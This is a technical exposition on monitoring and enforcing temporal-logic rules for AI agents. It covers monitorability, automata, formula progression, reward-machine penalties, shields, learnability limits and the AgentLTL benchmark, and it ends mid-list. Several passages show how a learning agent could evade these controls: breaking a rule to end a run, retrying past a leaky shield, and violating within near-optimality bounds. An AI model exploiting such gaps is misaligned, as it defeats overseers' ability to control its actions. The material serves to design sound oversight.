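Bauer and colleagues call a finite prefix *ugly* if no continuation can lead the monitor to a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied". A rule is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. R3 is not monitorable, because even the empty trace is ugly. F report is monitorable although it is not a safety property, which contradicts the common belief that monitoring suits only safety properties. R1 is also monitorable, because a violation always remains possible, though its monitor may never reach a verdict.

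Rules like R3 are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the 97 usable LTL formulas in the online collection behind Dwyer and colleagues' patterns, and 43 of those monitors could only output "undecided". This is probably partly because R3's pattern was the most frequent one in that survey. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) treats the high share as a weakness of the three-verdict approach and proposes a different LTL semantics to reduce it.

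The problem also arises with AI agents. Alamdari and colleagues use the same three verdicts to monitor language models, and one of their example requirements is that an agent must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. They note that the agent complies whether it pays at once or months later. If the labels are perfect, their monitor is sound, meaning every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict it reports is correct. But it will never report either verdict for this rule, even if the agent ignores every invoice.

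The verdict "undecided" also leaves out information that the laboratory has, because it is the same for an agent with three deliveries still on the shelf and an agent with none. In other work, Bauer and colleagues split this verdict in two, for a total of four verdicts, according to whether the rule would hold if the trace ended now. A monitor for R3 could then show whether any delivery is still waiting, but it still could not show that the agent had broken the rule.

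### Setting a deadline

The laboratory probably never wanted R3 in its literal form, because "eventually" includes the next century. It can replace "eventually" with a limit. Let F≤k φ mean that φ is true now or at one of the next k steps, which is shorthand for φ ∨ X φ ∨ XX φ and so on, up to k copies of X. With a limit of five steps, the rule becomes

G(receive → F≤5 dispose)

This is a safety property. If a delivery arrives at step 3 and the agent has not disposed of it by step 8, the first eight steps are a bad prefix, and the monitor can now report a violation. Doing nothing no longer guarantees compliance. This is consistent with Lamport's result about systems that halt, because a halted system in his sense repeats its entire last state, including any clock, while the laboratory's clock keeps running when the agent stops.

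The first drawback is that somebody has to choose the limit. If it is short, the agent breaks the rule whenever the waste collection comes a day late, and if it is long, material can sit on a shelf for weeks without any alarm. Five steps may also mean five seconds or five days, depending on how often the log gets a new entry.

Adding a deadline can also create a conflict between rules. If a "clear" can lift the hold and R3 has no deadline, the agent can obey both rules by waiting for the reviewer. If R3 has a five-step limit and the reviewer takes six steps, the agent must break either the hold or the deadline.

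The main drawback for enforcement is that the violation is completed when the time limit passes, without any act by the agent. A program between the agent and the world can block a forbidden order, but here it has nothing to block. It can only remind the agent as the limit approaches, or call a person.

### Checking at the end of the task

Alternatively, the laboratory can check for undisposed deliveries when the agent declares its task finished. This needs a new label, "done", for that declaration. With the past operator S, "since", the rule is

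G(done → ¬(¬dispose S (receive ∧ ¬dispose)))

The part in the outer brackets is true if a delivery has arrived and the agent has not disposed of anything since. The formula forbids the agent from declaring itself done in that situation. It is a safety property because a premature "done" is a permanent violation. The formula needs no number. Since "done" is an action of the agent, a program can refuse it while deliveries are waiting.

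But the check works only if the agent declares its task finished. An agent that restocks a laboratory all year may never do so, and neither will an agent that crashes. In both cases the rule holds even though the material stays where it is. The rule also doesn't limit how long a delivery can wait before the agent declares the task finished.

The check also misses deliveries that arrive after the agent has finished. In the trace "approve, order, done, receive", nothing is waiting at step 3, so the check passes, and the box then arrives with no agent to handle it. The laboratory could also forbid "done" while an order is outstanding, but the agent would then have to stay active until the supplier delivers. Laboratories that also want to limit the waiting time can combine the two repairs and set a deadline for "done" itself.

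### Rules that are hard to classify

The wording of a rule is a poor guide to its kind. *"Never stop monitoring"* sounds like a prohibition. Suppose it refers to an agent that takes temperature readings from a freezer, with the labels "read" for a reading and "off" for switching the sensor off. There are at least three ways to write it:

- G read requires a reading at every step. It is a safety property, and a single missed reading breaks it.
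- G ¬off forbids the agent to switch the sensor off. It is a safety property too, but an agent that never takes a reading in the first place complies.
- G F read requires the readings to continue forever. It is a liveness property, and a gap of a month does not break it.

The laboratory most likely wants a maximum gap between readings. That requirement, G F≤k read, is a safety property. The newsletter Computer Things gives the same classification to a similar rule, that a batch job must start at least once per hour.

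The deadline in *"Report within 24 hours of a flag"* makes the rule behave like a safety property, even though it sounds like a duty. Whether it strictly is one depends on how the clock advances. Suppose a trace has a flag at hour 0, followed by uneventful steps at hours 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and so on, each halving the time that remains. The trace goes on forever without reaching hour 24, and it violates the rule because no report ever comes. Yet every finite prefix leaves time to report, so the trace has no bad prefix.

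No real laboratory produces such a trace. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) addresses this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as that time keeps moving forward. Under that condition, every violation of the 24-hour rule has a bad prefix, which ends at the first step after the deadline.

If the log gains an entry only when something happens, an agent that stops acting after the flag adds no entries, and a monitor that waits for the next entry will wait forever. The monitor therefore needs a timer that adds a step even when the agent does nothing.

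The rule "only finitely many attempts", applied for example to an agent retrying a failed instrument run, requires the attempts to stop eventually but doesn't cap their number. Its formula is F G ¬attempt, "from some point on, no more attempts". This is a liveness property, because after any number of attempts the agent can still comply by stopping. It is also not monitorable. Even after a million attempts, the monitor outputs "undecided", because the agent might stop now or continue forever.

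Reading the rule over finite traces does not help, because in LTLf F G ¬attempt, like G F report, concerns only the last step. What the laboratory needs is a number. "At most three attempts" is

¬F(attempt ∧ X F(attempt ∧ X F(attempt ∧ X F attempt)))

This is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefixes end with the fourth attempt. Since an attempt is an action by the agent, a program between the agent and the instrument can block the fourth attempt before it starts.

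## Automata that remember whether A has happened

A monitor for R1, G(flag → G ¬order), does not have to reread the log before every verdict. It only has to keep track of whether a reviewer has flagged the project and whether the agent has already broken the rule. A finite-state machine can do this with three states:

- *clean*: no flag so far
- *flagged*: at least one flag, but no order with it or after it
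- *violated*: an order in the same step as a flag, or after one

The machine starts in *clean*. At each step it looks up its current state and the step's labels in this table to find its next state:

| Current state | Neither flag nor order | Order only | Flag only | Flag and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean | flagged | violated |
| flagged | flagged | violated | flagged | violated |
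| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The other five labels never change the state, so the table leaves them out. A flag and an order in the same step lead from *clean* to *violated* because R1's ban includes the step of the flag. If the ban should start one step later, that entry becomes *flagged* and the rest of the table stays the same.

Given the trace "approve, order, receive, flag, order, receive, dispose", the machine stays in *clean* for three steps, moves to *flagged* at step 4 and to *violated* at step 5, and stays there. If the flag comes after the second "receive" instead, the machine ends in *flagged*, and the agent has complied.

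This is a *deterministic finite automaton* because the current state and the step's labels always determine exactly one next state. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) also gives such an automaton a set of final states, and the automaton accepts a finite trace if the trace ends in one of them. The machine for R1 accepts exactly the bad prefixes if *violated* is the only final state, and exactly the finite traces that comply if the final states are *clean* and *flagged*. Attaching a reward to each transition would turn the automaton into a reward machine.

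### Why one state can replace the history

The machine doesn't need to store the log because its state determines which continuations comply with R1. From *clean*, the whole trace complies exactly when the rest of it satisfies R1. From *flagged*, it complies exactly when the rest contains no order. From *violated*, no continuation can make the trace comply. Two logs that lead to the same state therefore leave the agent with the same options under R1, whatever their lengths, and two bits are enough to store that state.

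No automaton with fewer states would work. An order is allowed from *clean* but not from *flagged*, and *violated* is the only state from which no continuation is allowed, so merging any two states would misclassify some sequence. De Giacomo and colleagues use the same test to shrink larger automata. A program merges states that behave identically on every future input, which produces the unique smallest automaton for the rule.

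The laboratory should still keep the log, because the state *flagged* does not record who raised the concern, when, or how many reviewers agreed. The laboratory also needs the log if it adopts a rule while the agent is already working. A new machine for R1 starts in *clean*, even if a reviewer flagged the project yesterday. To make the ban cover that flag, someone has to run the old log through the new machine first.

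### When a review clears the flag

The milder rule, G(flag → (¬order W clear)), needs the same three states. In this table, every column except the first is for steps without a "clear":

| Current state | Clear, with or without other labels | Flag and order | Order only | Flag only | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | violated | clean | flagged | clean |
| flagged | clean | violated | violated | flagged | flagged |
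| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The main change is the added transition from *flagged* back to *clean*. On "flag, clear, order", this machine moves to *flagged*, returns to *clean* and stays there, while R1's machine ends in *violated*. No transition leads out of *violated*, because a reviewer who clears the project after a forbidden order does not undo the order.

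The table also shows, more plainly than the formula, that an order is allowed in the same step as a "clear", even if the agent placed the order just before the reviewer's message arrived. A laboratory that records several events per step may want to change that entry.

The machine's state records whether any flag is open but not how many are, so one reviewer's "clear" cancels every open concern.

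### Rewriting the rule after each step

*Formula progression* does the same job without a table. After each step, a program rewrites the rule into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give rules for this. Write P(φ, σ) for the result of rewriting φ after a step with the set of labels σ:

- P(p, σ) is true if p is in σ, and false otherwise.
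- P(¬φ, σ) = ¬P(φ, σ)
- P(φ ∧ ψ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∧ P(ψ, σ), and likewise for ∨ and →.
- P(X φ, σ) = φ
- P(G φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∧ G φ
- P(F φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∨ F φ
- P(φ U ψ, σ) = P(ψ, σ) ∨ (P(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The rule for G splits "always φ" into "φ now" and "always φ from the next step on". The other rules also follow the meaning of their operators, so a trace satisfies a formula exactly when the part of the trace after the first step satisfies the rewritten formula.

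At a step without a flag, "flag → G ¬order" becomes true, so R1 becomes "true ∧ R1", which is just R1. At step 4 of the sample trace, the flag is true and there is no order. The inner formula G ¬order becomes "true ∧ G ¬order", and the whole rule becomes

G ¬order ∧ R1

At step 5 the order makes ¬order false, so the conjunction is false. The full run, next to the states of the machine, is:

| Step | Label | State after the step | What the rest must satisfy |
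|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | clean | R1 |
| 2 | order | clean | R1 |
| 3 | receive | clean | R1 |
| 4 | flag | flagged | G ¬order ∧ R1 |
| 5 | order | violated | false |
| 6 | receive | violated | false |
| 7 | dispose | violated | false |

Each state of the machine corresponds to one formula. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that, for LTLf in general, progressing a formula through a history has the same effect as advancing the automaton's state through that history.

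The program has to simplify the formula as it runs, because each further flag adds another copy of G ¬order. Bauer and Falcone acknowledge that formulas can grow with the number of events, but report that simple rules for shortening them usually prevent this.

If progression arrives at "false", the trace so far is a bad prefix, and if it arrives at "true", it is a good prefix. But progression can miss a violation. One example is the conflict between R3 and the hold rule. After "receive, flag", the rewritten rules include

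F dispose ∧ G ¬dispose

No continuation can satisfy this formula, but if nothing else happens, the rewriting rules return it unchanged at every step and the verdict stays "undecided". A program that recognises the two halves as opposites would catch this contradiction, but only if it checks both rules together. Catching every contradiction requires a full test of whether any trace can satisfy the formula, which can take a lot of computation. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this gap and quote Bauer and Falcone's view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. That view may be too optimistic for a laboratory where different people write the rules, because rules that are sensible individually can conflict when combined.

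### Building the machine in advance

A program can also compile the formula into an automaton before the agent starts. Each step then takes one table lookup, and the compiler can check in advance which states have no compliant continuation. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) notes that rewriting the formula has more run-time overhead than a finite-state machine, but requires no translation and allows the formula to change during the run. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) adds that this overhead is harder to predict because the size of the formula depends on what happens during the run.

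Alamdari and colleagues chose progression to monitor language models for two reasons. First, it keeps each rule readable, so the monitor can report which rule the agent broke, and what remains of the rule can go straight into the model's prompt. After a flag, for example, the agent could receive the reminder "no more orders". Second, developers can add and remove rules without recompiling an automaton.

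Separate automata offer much of that flexibility too. If the laboratory keeps one automaton per rule, it can add a rule by building one new automaton, without changing the others. De Giacomo and colleagues tested a version of this on agents that receive new goals while working and must plan for old and new goals together. One program stored an automaton for each goal and updated its current state. The other progressed the old goals and compiled the results again whenever a new goal arrived. In the simplest plant-care task, the program with stored automata added all 30 goals within the one-hour limit, averaging about 9 seconds per goal. The other added 19, averaging about 155 seconds. A monitor can rewrite a formula without compiling it, so these results are not evidence against using progression for monitoring.

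The two methods can also be combined. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) uses progression to build the automaton, adding each state only when the search needs it. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas as the states of an automaton. Its program treats two formulas as one state if they are equivalent in propositional logic, which guarantees that the number of states is finite. For R1, this produces the three formulas in the table above.

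### Endless traces and Büchi automata

A finite automaton accepts or rejects a trace based on its state when the trace ends, so this test can't be applied to an infinite trace. R1 doesn't need a final state, because a trace complies exactly when the machine never enters *violated*. Duret-Lutz and colleagues describe this as the general pattern for safety properties, in which a deterministic automaton rejects a trace only by reaching a state it can never leave.

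R3, G(receive → F dispose), has no bad prefixes, so its machine cannot have a state that marks a permanent violation. It needs two states, *empty*, in which no delivery is waiting for disposal, and *waiting*, in which at least one is. A delivery without a disposal in the same step leads to *waiting*, and any disposal leads to *empty*. Other steps leave the state unchanged.

The agent complies on a finite trace if the machine ends in *empty*, and on an infinite trace if the machine is in *empty* infinitely often. One visit is not enough, since the agent might dispose of its first delivery and keep the second forever. The machine need not stay in *empty*, because a laboratory may keep receiving and disposing of material forever.

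This way of judging endless traces is called *Büchi acceptance*, after the mathematician Julius Richard Büchi, who introduced it in 1962. A Büchi automaton has accepting states and accepts an endless trace if it visits at least one of them infinitely often. No finite number of visits determines whether the trace is accepted, which is why a monitor for R3 always reports "undecided".

Some rules also require *nondeterminism*, where the automaton may have several possible next states and accepts if at least one sequence of choices meets the acceptance condition. For example, F G ¬attempt allows only finitely many attempts. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can guess that the last attempt has happened and move to an accepting state, after which any further attempt makes that sequence of choices fail.

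A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot recognise this rule. Suppose one did. If it reads only steps without attempts, it must eventually visit an accepting state, because a trace without further attempts complies. The trace can then include one attempt, followed by steps without attempts until the automaton visits an accepting state again. Repeating this forever produces a trace with infinitely many attempts, which violates the rule, but the automaton accepts it because it visits accepting states infinitely often.

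### How large the machine can get

A monitor cannot guess the future, so it has to follow all the choices of a nondeterministic automaton at once. It does this by keeping the set of states that the automaton could be in. An automaton with n states has 2^n such sets, and a deterministic machine may need a separate state for each. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, worked out the worst cases for safety properties:

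| Starting from | Result | Worst-case size |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula of length n | nondeterministic Büchi automaton | 2^O(n) |
| nondeterministic Büchi automaton of size n | automaton for all bad prefixes | 2^Θ(n) |
| LTL formula of length n | automaton for all bad prefixes | between 2^(2^Ω(√n)) and 2^(2^O(n)) |

O(n) means "at most proportional to n", Ω(√n) means "at least proportional to the square root of n", and Θ(n) means "proportional to n, up to constant factors". The double exponential in the last row comes from applying the two earlier translations one after the other.

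The lower bound shows that some formulas need machines of doubly exponential size. Kupferman and Vardi's example resembles a laboratory log that records item codes of k binary digits, one digit per step. The rule requires the first inspection marker to be followed by a code that has not appeared before. The machine has to remember which of the 2^k codes it has seen, and there are 2^(2^k) possible sets of codes. With five digits, that is 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets. The formula's length grows only with the square of k, which is why the bound contains a square root.

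A monitor can avoid building the whole deterministic automaton by storing only the current set of possible states and updating it at each step. Its memory is then at most exponential in the length of the formula.

Kupferman and Vardi also propose a smaller automaton that has to catch only one bad prefix of each violating trace. For most natural safety formulas, this avoids the second exponential. They designed it for checking a system before use, where the step at which an error appears hardly matters. The step does matter for blocking, and one automaton that meets their definition for G ¬order reports each forbidden order one step late, after the order has gone out.

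The worst cases are also a poor guide to typical rules. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the double exponential is rare in practice for LTLf. Duret-Lutz and colleagues found that 40 of the 55 formulas in Dwyer and colleagues' catalogue are *obligations*, which are combinations of safety properties and properties such as F report that a finite prefix can satisfy. Programs can shrink deterministic automata for obligations almost as easily as ordinary finite automata. R1 and R2 are obligations, but R3 is not.

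### Twenty items

Size becomes a practical problem when the laboratory tracks items separately. Suppose it has 20 items, each with its own flag and order labels and its own copy of R1. The copies are independent, so a flag on one item doesn't affect the others.

A single machine for all 20 copies has to remember which items have flags. There are 2^20 possible sets, and the machine must distinguish all of them, because for any two different sets there is an item that the agent may order after one and not after the other. With one more state for *violated*, the total is

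2^20 + 1 = 1,048,577

A standard way to combine automata is the *product*, which has one state for every combination of the component machines' states. For 20 machines with three states each, that is 3^20 states, or about 3.5 billion. Most of these combinations contain at least one violation, and minimisation merges all the ones that do into a single state.

Twenty separate machines need only three states each, 60 in total. Without a violation, they still hold 20 bits of information, as much as one combined machine would, but a program doesn't have to write out transition tables for about a million states. Separate machines also show which item caused the violation, and if the supplier adds a new item, the laboratory starts one more machine in *clean*.

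Unlike separate machines, a single combined machine can detect when two rules, such as R3 and the hold rule, can no longer both be satisfied. Copies of R1 never conflict, because the agent can comply with all of them by not ordering, so the laboratory loses nothing by keeping their machines separate.

### What finite memory can hold

A finite automaton can count up to a fixed limit. For "at most N orders", with at most one order per step, it needs N + 2 states: one for each number of orders from 0 to N and one for *violated*. None of these can be merged, because the agent has a different number of orders left in each. A cap of 1,000 orders needs 1,002 states, but a program can store the current state in ten bits and compute the next one by adding 1 after each order.

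A finite automaton cannot compare two counts that have no limit. For example, the laboratory might try to repair the problem with two reviewers by allowing an order only if there have been at least as many clears as flags. Suppose an automaton with m states enforces this rule. There are m + 1 histories consisting of 0 to m flags, so two of them, with i and j flags and i < j, must end in the same state. If each is followed by i clears and an order, the rule allows the order after i flags and forbids it after j. But the automaton is in the same state before both orders, so it either allows both or forbids both, and therefore does not enforce the rule.

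Pushdown machines, which have an unlimited stack as memory, can make this comparison. An ordinary program with an integer counter can also make it for any number of flags a laboratory will ever have. If a tool accepts only finite automata, the laboratory has to set a maximum number of open flags, for example by stopping all orders permanently when there are ten.

Some rules can be checked with finite memory but cannot be expressed in LTL. "The agent reports at every even step" needs a machine with three states: one for when the next step is odd, one for when it is even, and *violated*. LTL cannot express this rule, just as LTLf cannot require a countersignature on every second order. Consider traces with i reporting steps, then one silent step, then reports forever. Such a trace complies exactly when i is even, because the silent step is then an odd step. But an LTL formula with n occurrences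 of X has the same truth value for every i greater than n, so it is wrong for either i = n + 1 or i = n + 2.

The formula X report ∧ G(report → XX report) is too strict, because a single report at an odd step would require the agent to report at all later odd steps as well. The laboratory can instead have the labelling function add a label "even" to every second step and write G(even → report). This formula is correct, but it relies on the labelling function to track which steps are even.

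## Reward machines and when a penalty amounts to a prohibition

The automaton for R1, which forbids orders after a flag, shows whether the agent has broken the rule. To train an agent to follow the rule, the laboratory also needs a reward for each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 and later gave a cleaner definition. A *simple reward machine* is a finite-state machine with a number on every transition. It consists of:

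- a finite set U of states, including a starting state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, which end the run (F may be empty)
- a function δu : U × 2^P → U ∪ F, which gives the next state
- a function δr : U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the reward

P is the set of event labels, so both functions take the current state and the current step's labels as input. In the general form, δr returns a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can depend on details that the labels don't include, such as the price of an order.

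To turn R1's automaton into a reward machine, the laboratory keeps the states *clean*, *flagged* and *violated* and assigns a reward of −K to every transition that enters *violated* and 0 to all others. On the trace "approve, order, receive, flag, order, receive, dispose", the machine outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, −K, 0, 0, so only the second of the two identical orders is penalized.

This machine subtracts K only once. After the first violation it stays in *violated*, where further orders carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason left to obey R1. To penalize every forbidden order, the laboratory has to put −K on orders in *violated* as well.

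### Pairing the machine with the environment

Standard learning algorithms cannot use this reward directly, because the same order in the same environment state costs 0 before the flag and K after it. The *product construction* solves this by treating the environment's state s and the machine's state u as one combined state (s, u):

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δu(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

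r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δr(u, L(s, a, s′))

p gives the environment's transition probabilities and L is the labelling function. The environment moves as before, L assigns labels to each step, and the labels determine the machine's next state and the reward. An order before the flag starts from (s, clean), and an order after it starts from (s, flagged). The reward depends only on the current combined state, the action and the next combined state, so it is Markovian.

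In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) proved for a similar kind of machine that any strategy has the same expected value in the product as in the original problem. An optimal policy for the product needs no memory beyond the combined state. The agent therefore doesn't need the log, but it does need to see the machine's state, because otherwise the penalty would appear random.

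For R1, the product has at most three times as many states as the environment. Tracking 20 items separately is harder for a learner than for a monitor, because an algorithm that stores a value for every combined state needs 2^20 entries per environment state, one for each combination of flags. A neural network can avoid the table by taking the states of 20 separate machines as inputs.

### The penalty is a price

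Suppose a reviewer has flagged the project, and finishing its task earns 100. The agent can order the missing material now, which breaks R1 and finishes the task in 10 steps. It can also make do with what it has and finish in 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes are worth

forbidden: 100 × 0.99^10 ≈ 90.4

permitted: 100 × 0.99^50 ≈ 60.5

before any penalty. The forbidden order is the agent's first action, so the penalty counts in full. The optimal policy obeys R1 only if 90.4 − K is less than 60.5, which means that K must exceed about 29.9. A penalty of 25 lowers the agent's total but does not change what it does.

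If the labelling function catches only 90% of forbidden orders, the average penalty is 0.9K, and K must exceed about 33.3. Some other changes move the threshold much further:

| Change to the example | K must exceed |
|---|---|
| none | 29.9 |
| the machine charges K when the task ends, at step 10 | 33.1 |
| the permitted route takes 200 steps | 77.0 |
| there is no permitted route | 90.4 |
| the labelling function catches 10% of forbidden orders | 299 |
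| the task reward is 1,000 | 299 |

If a laboratory knows the most an agent could gain from a violation and how often it would catch one, it can set the penalty K high enough that the optimal policy never violates R1. If somebody later adds a more valuable task, the same K may be too low.

Choosing a very large K to be safe causes a different problem. R1 also forbids an order in the same step as a flag, and the agent may not be able to foresee the flag. If 1% of orders coincide with a new flag, even an order from *clean* carries an expected penalty of 0.01K. Once K exceeds about 2,994, this penalty exceeds the 29.9 gained by the faster route, so the optimal policy takes the slow route even when nobody has flagged the project.

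### Ending the run, limiting the cost or removing the action

One alternative is to make *violated* a terminal state. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this in their example of a robot that delivers coffee in an office, where the run ends without a reward if the robot steps on a decoration. In the laboratory, a forbidden order would then earn 0 instead of 90.4, and the permitted route would still earn 60.5. The deterrent grows with the task reward, so the laboratory does not have to adjust it. It works even with a poor labelling function, because the permitted route remains better as long as the function catches more than about 33% of violations.

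But ending the run only takes away future rewards, so an agent with no permitted route loses nothing when the run ends. If each step gives a reward of −2, for example to discourage delay, the permitted route is worth about −18.5, while a forbidden order gives −2 and ends the run. The optimal policy is then to break the rule to end the run.

The laboratory can also leave violations out of the reward and have the agent maximise its reward while keeping the probability of entering *violated* at or below a limit d. This limit applies however large the task reward is. The optimal policy never takes the forbidden route if d = 0, but if d = 0.01 it can take that route in 1% of runs, which raises its average reward from 60.5 to 60.8. Many algorithms for this problem adjust a penalty during training until the limit holds, so the agent may still break the rule often while it learns.

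Finally, the laboratory can remove the order action whenever the machine is in *flagged*. No policy can then choose it, whether trained or untrained, and whatever the rewards are. A shield does this at run time. With a labelling function that makes no mistakes, the optimal policies compare as follows:

| Mechanism | Task reward of 1,000 | No permitted route | Each step costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
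| Penalty of 40 | orders | orders | orders |
| Run ends at a violation | complies | gains nothing by complying | orders |
| Cost limit of zero | complies | complies | complies |
| Order action removed | complies | complies | complies |

Removing actions cannot stop an order placed in the same step as an unforeseen flag, so it suits the version of R1 whose ban starts one step later. It also depends on recognising an order before it goes out. Suppose the check has an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, and a blocked attempt only delays the agent by one step. Trying until an order gets through is then worth about 83.0, compared with 60.5 for the permitted route. A learning agent could discover this, so a laboratory that removes actions may also want to penalise attempts.

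### What an agent can learn from finite data

Another approach drops rewards and trains the agent to maximise the probability that its trace satisfies an LTL formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied which formulas allow a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee after finitely many samples. This guarantee requires the algorithm to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

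They proved that such an algorithm exists only for *finitary* formulas, whose truth on any trace is determined by its first H steps, for some fixed H. R1 is a safety property, but it is not finitary, because a flag and an order can arrive arbitrarily late. R2, the rule that approval must come before any order, is also a safety property that is not finitary. R3, the duty to dispose of deliveries eventually, is not finitary either. Whether a rule is a safety or liveness property determines what a monitor can report, but none of the three rules has this learning guarantee.

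Their proof uses pairs of almost identical environments. In the laboratory example, suppose the project has a flag and the agent must choose between two modes of a restocking program. In one environment, the first mode has a probability p of placing an order at each step, and the second has the same probability of shutting the program down for good. In the other environment, the modes are swapped. Always choosing the mode that can shut the program down satisfies R1 with certainty, while always choosing the other mode eventually leads to an order with probability 1, no matter how small p is.

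Until the learner has seen an order or a shutdown, it cannot tell the environments apart. The chance of seeing either in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which leads to the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,609 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no finite N is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on such environments, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

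The agent can still obey R1 in some environments, because the theorem concerns a single algorithm that must work in all of them, including those where the agent doesn't know which actions lead to orders. If orders come only from a function that the agent calls itself, it can obey R1 without learning anything, by never calling that function after a flag. The theorem matters where orders are a side effect of something else, as with the restocking program.

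A fixed maximum run length also helps. If every run stops after 1,000 steps, R1 becomes finitary, and so does R3 with a deadline. Knowing only that each run will end is not enough. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, note that LTLf goals are *reachability* goals, where the agent tries to reach a target state at some point, and that these have no PAC guarantee unless the learner knows something about transition probabilities.

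Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy for a discounted reward machine from finitely many samples. Discounting makes this possible because rewards far enough in the future hardly affect the total, but it weakens the prohibition for the same reason. With a penalty of K = 40 and a discount factor of 0.99, a forbidden sequence of actions completed 368 steps into the run lowers the total by less than 1.

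A guarantee of near-optimality also allows early violations, because it covers only the agent's total reward. With K = 40, the forbidden route is worth 50.4 and the permitted route 60.5. A policy that takes the forbidden route in 9% of runs loses only about 0.9 on average, so it is within 1 of the optimum even though it regularly breaks R1.

Changing the rewards cannot remove this gap in general. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved that no translation from reachability goals to discounted rewards preserves optimal or near-optimal policies in every environment. A suitable discount factor may exist for a particular environment, but as *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) points out, the learner does not know it in advance.

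Palasamudram and colleagues instead give up the fixed number of samples. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k, and collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2^k of the optimum with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the assumption becomes true at stage 10. Later, the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the second best, so any stage that succeeds finds an optimal policy. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm finds is optimal, but the laboratory does not know which stage that is, so it cannot tell when it has trained long enough.

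### Noisy rewards and unlimited counts

An ordinary reward machine outputs a fixed reward on each transition. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, each transition instead outputs a probability distribution from which the environment draws the reward. The paper's example is a miner who sells ore at fluctuating prices. The paper proves that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if they have the same average reward after every sequence of labels. A penalty of 3,000 imposed at random on one in a hundred forbidden sequences therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as a penalty of 30 imposed every time.

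Stochastic machines are mainly useful when the agent has to infer the machine from its rewards. With noisy rewards, earlier methods either found no machine that fitted the data or built a very large one that also fitted the noise. The new algorithm needs to know how far rewards can vary from their average, and it can miss differences smaller than that. If some rewards vary by 5 in either direction, it may treat a penalty of 2 on a steadier reward as noise and learn a machine that omits R1.

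A more basic drawback of inferring a prohibition from rewards is that the agent has to break the rule to discover it. Rens and Raskin's method learns an unknown reward machine by trying sequences of events, and assumes that the environment can be reset afterwards, which is impossible if, for example, a supplier has already shipped a laboratory's order.

If the laboratory supplies the machine, this problem largely disappears. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe algorithms that use each real step to update the agent's estimates for every machine state. When the agent places a permitted order in *clean*, the algorithm also looks up the reward the same order would have earned in *flagged* and learns from it, so the agent can learn to avoid forbidden orders without placing one.

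*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) covers rules that need unlimited counting, such as a ban on orders until reviewers have cleared as many concerns as they have raised. A pushdown reward machine adds a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. To enforce the ban, it can add a mark to the stack for each concern raised, remove one for each concern cleared, and give a penalty of K for any order placed while a mark remains. The paper's own example is an agent that finds a treasure in a maze and has to return by the same path.

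The drawback of a stack is a larger policy. If the marks record which of two reviewers raised each flag, and there can be up to 20 open flags, the stack can have 2,097,151 different contents, and a policy that sees the whole stack may need an entry for each. A policy that sees only the top mark has three cases to consider: no mark, the first reviewer's or the second's. The top mark is enough to decide whether an order is forbidden now, but it may not be enough to decide whether waiting is worthwhile, since this can depend on how many flags are still open. A stack also works only if clears arrive in the reverse order of the flags, or if it doesn't matter whose flag each clear removes.

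Varricchione and colleagues compare their machines with counting reward automata, which use counters instead of a stack. Two counters are enough to express anything a computer can compute, but the policy grows with the range of values that the counters can take.

### One specification for blocking and training

*AgentLTL* uses the same temporal rules to block an agent's tool calls and to train it. A procedure is a list of constraints κᵢ, each with a positive weight wᵢ. The compliance score of a trace is

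C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

The weight depends on the kind of constraint: 4 for the overall order of the calls, 3 for the order of particular pairs of calls, 3 for the number of calls, 2 for choosing the right branch, 1.5 for arguments taken from the prompt, and 1 for exact arguments.

The benchmark has 12 templates for tasks such as loops, branches and processing every item on a list. Each comes in five levels of difficulty, and the correct solutions take between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have neutral names such as "tool_a", so a model cannot guess the procedure from the names. Seven open-weight models each completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

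- *Baseline*: nothing intervenes, and the program scores the finished trace.
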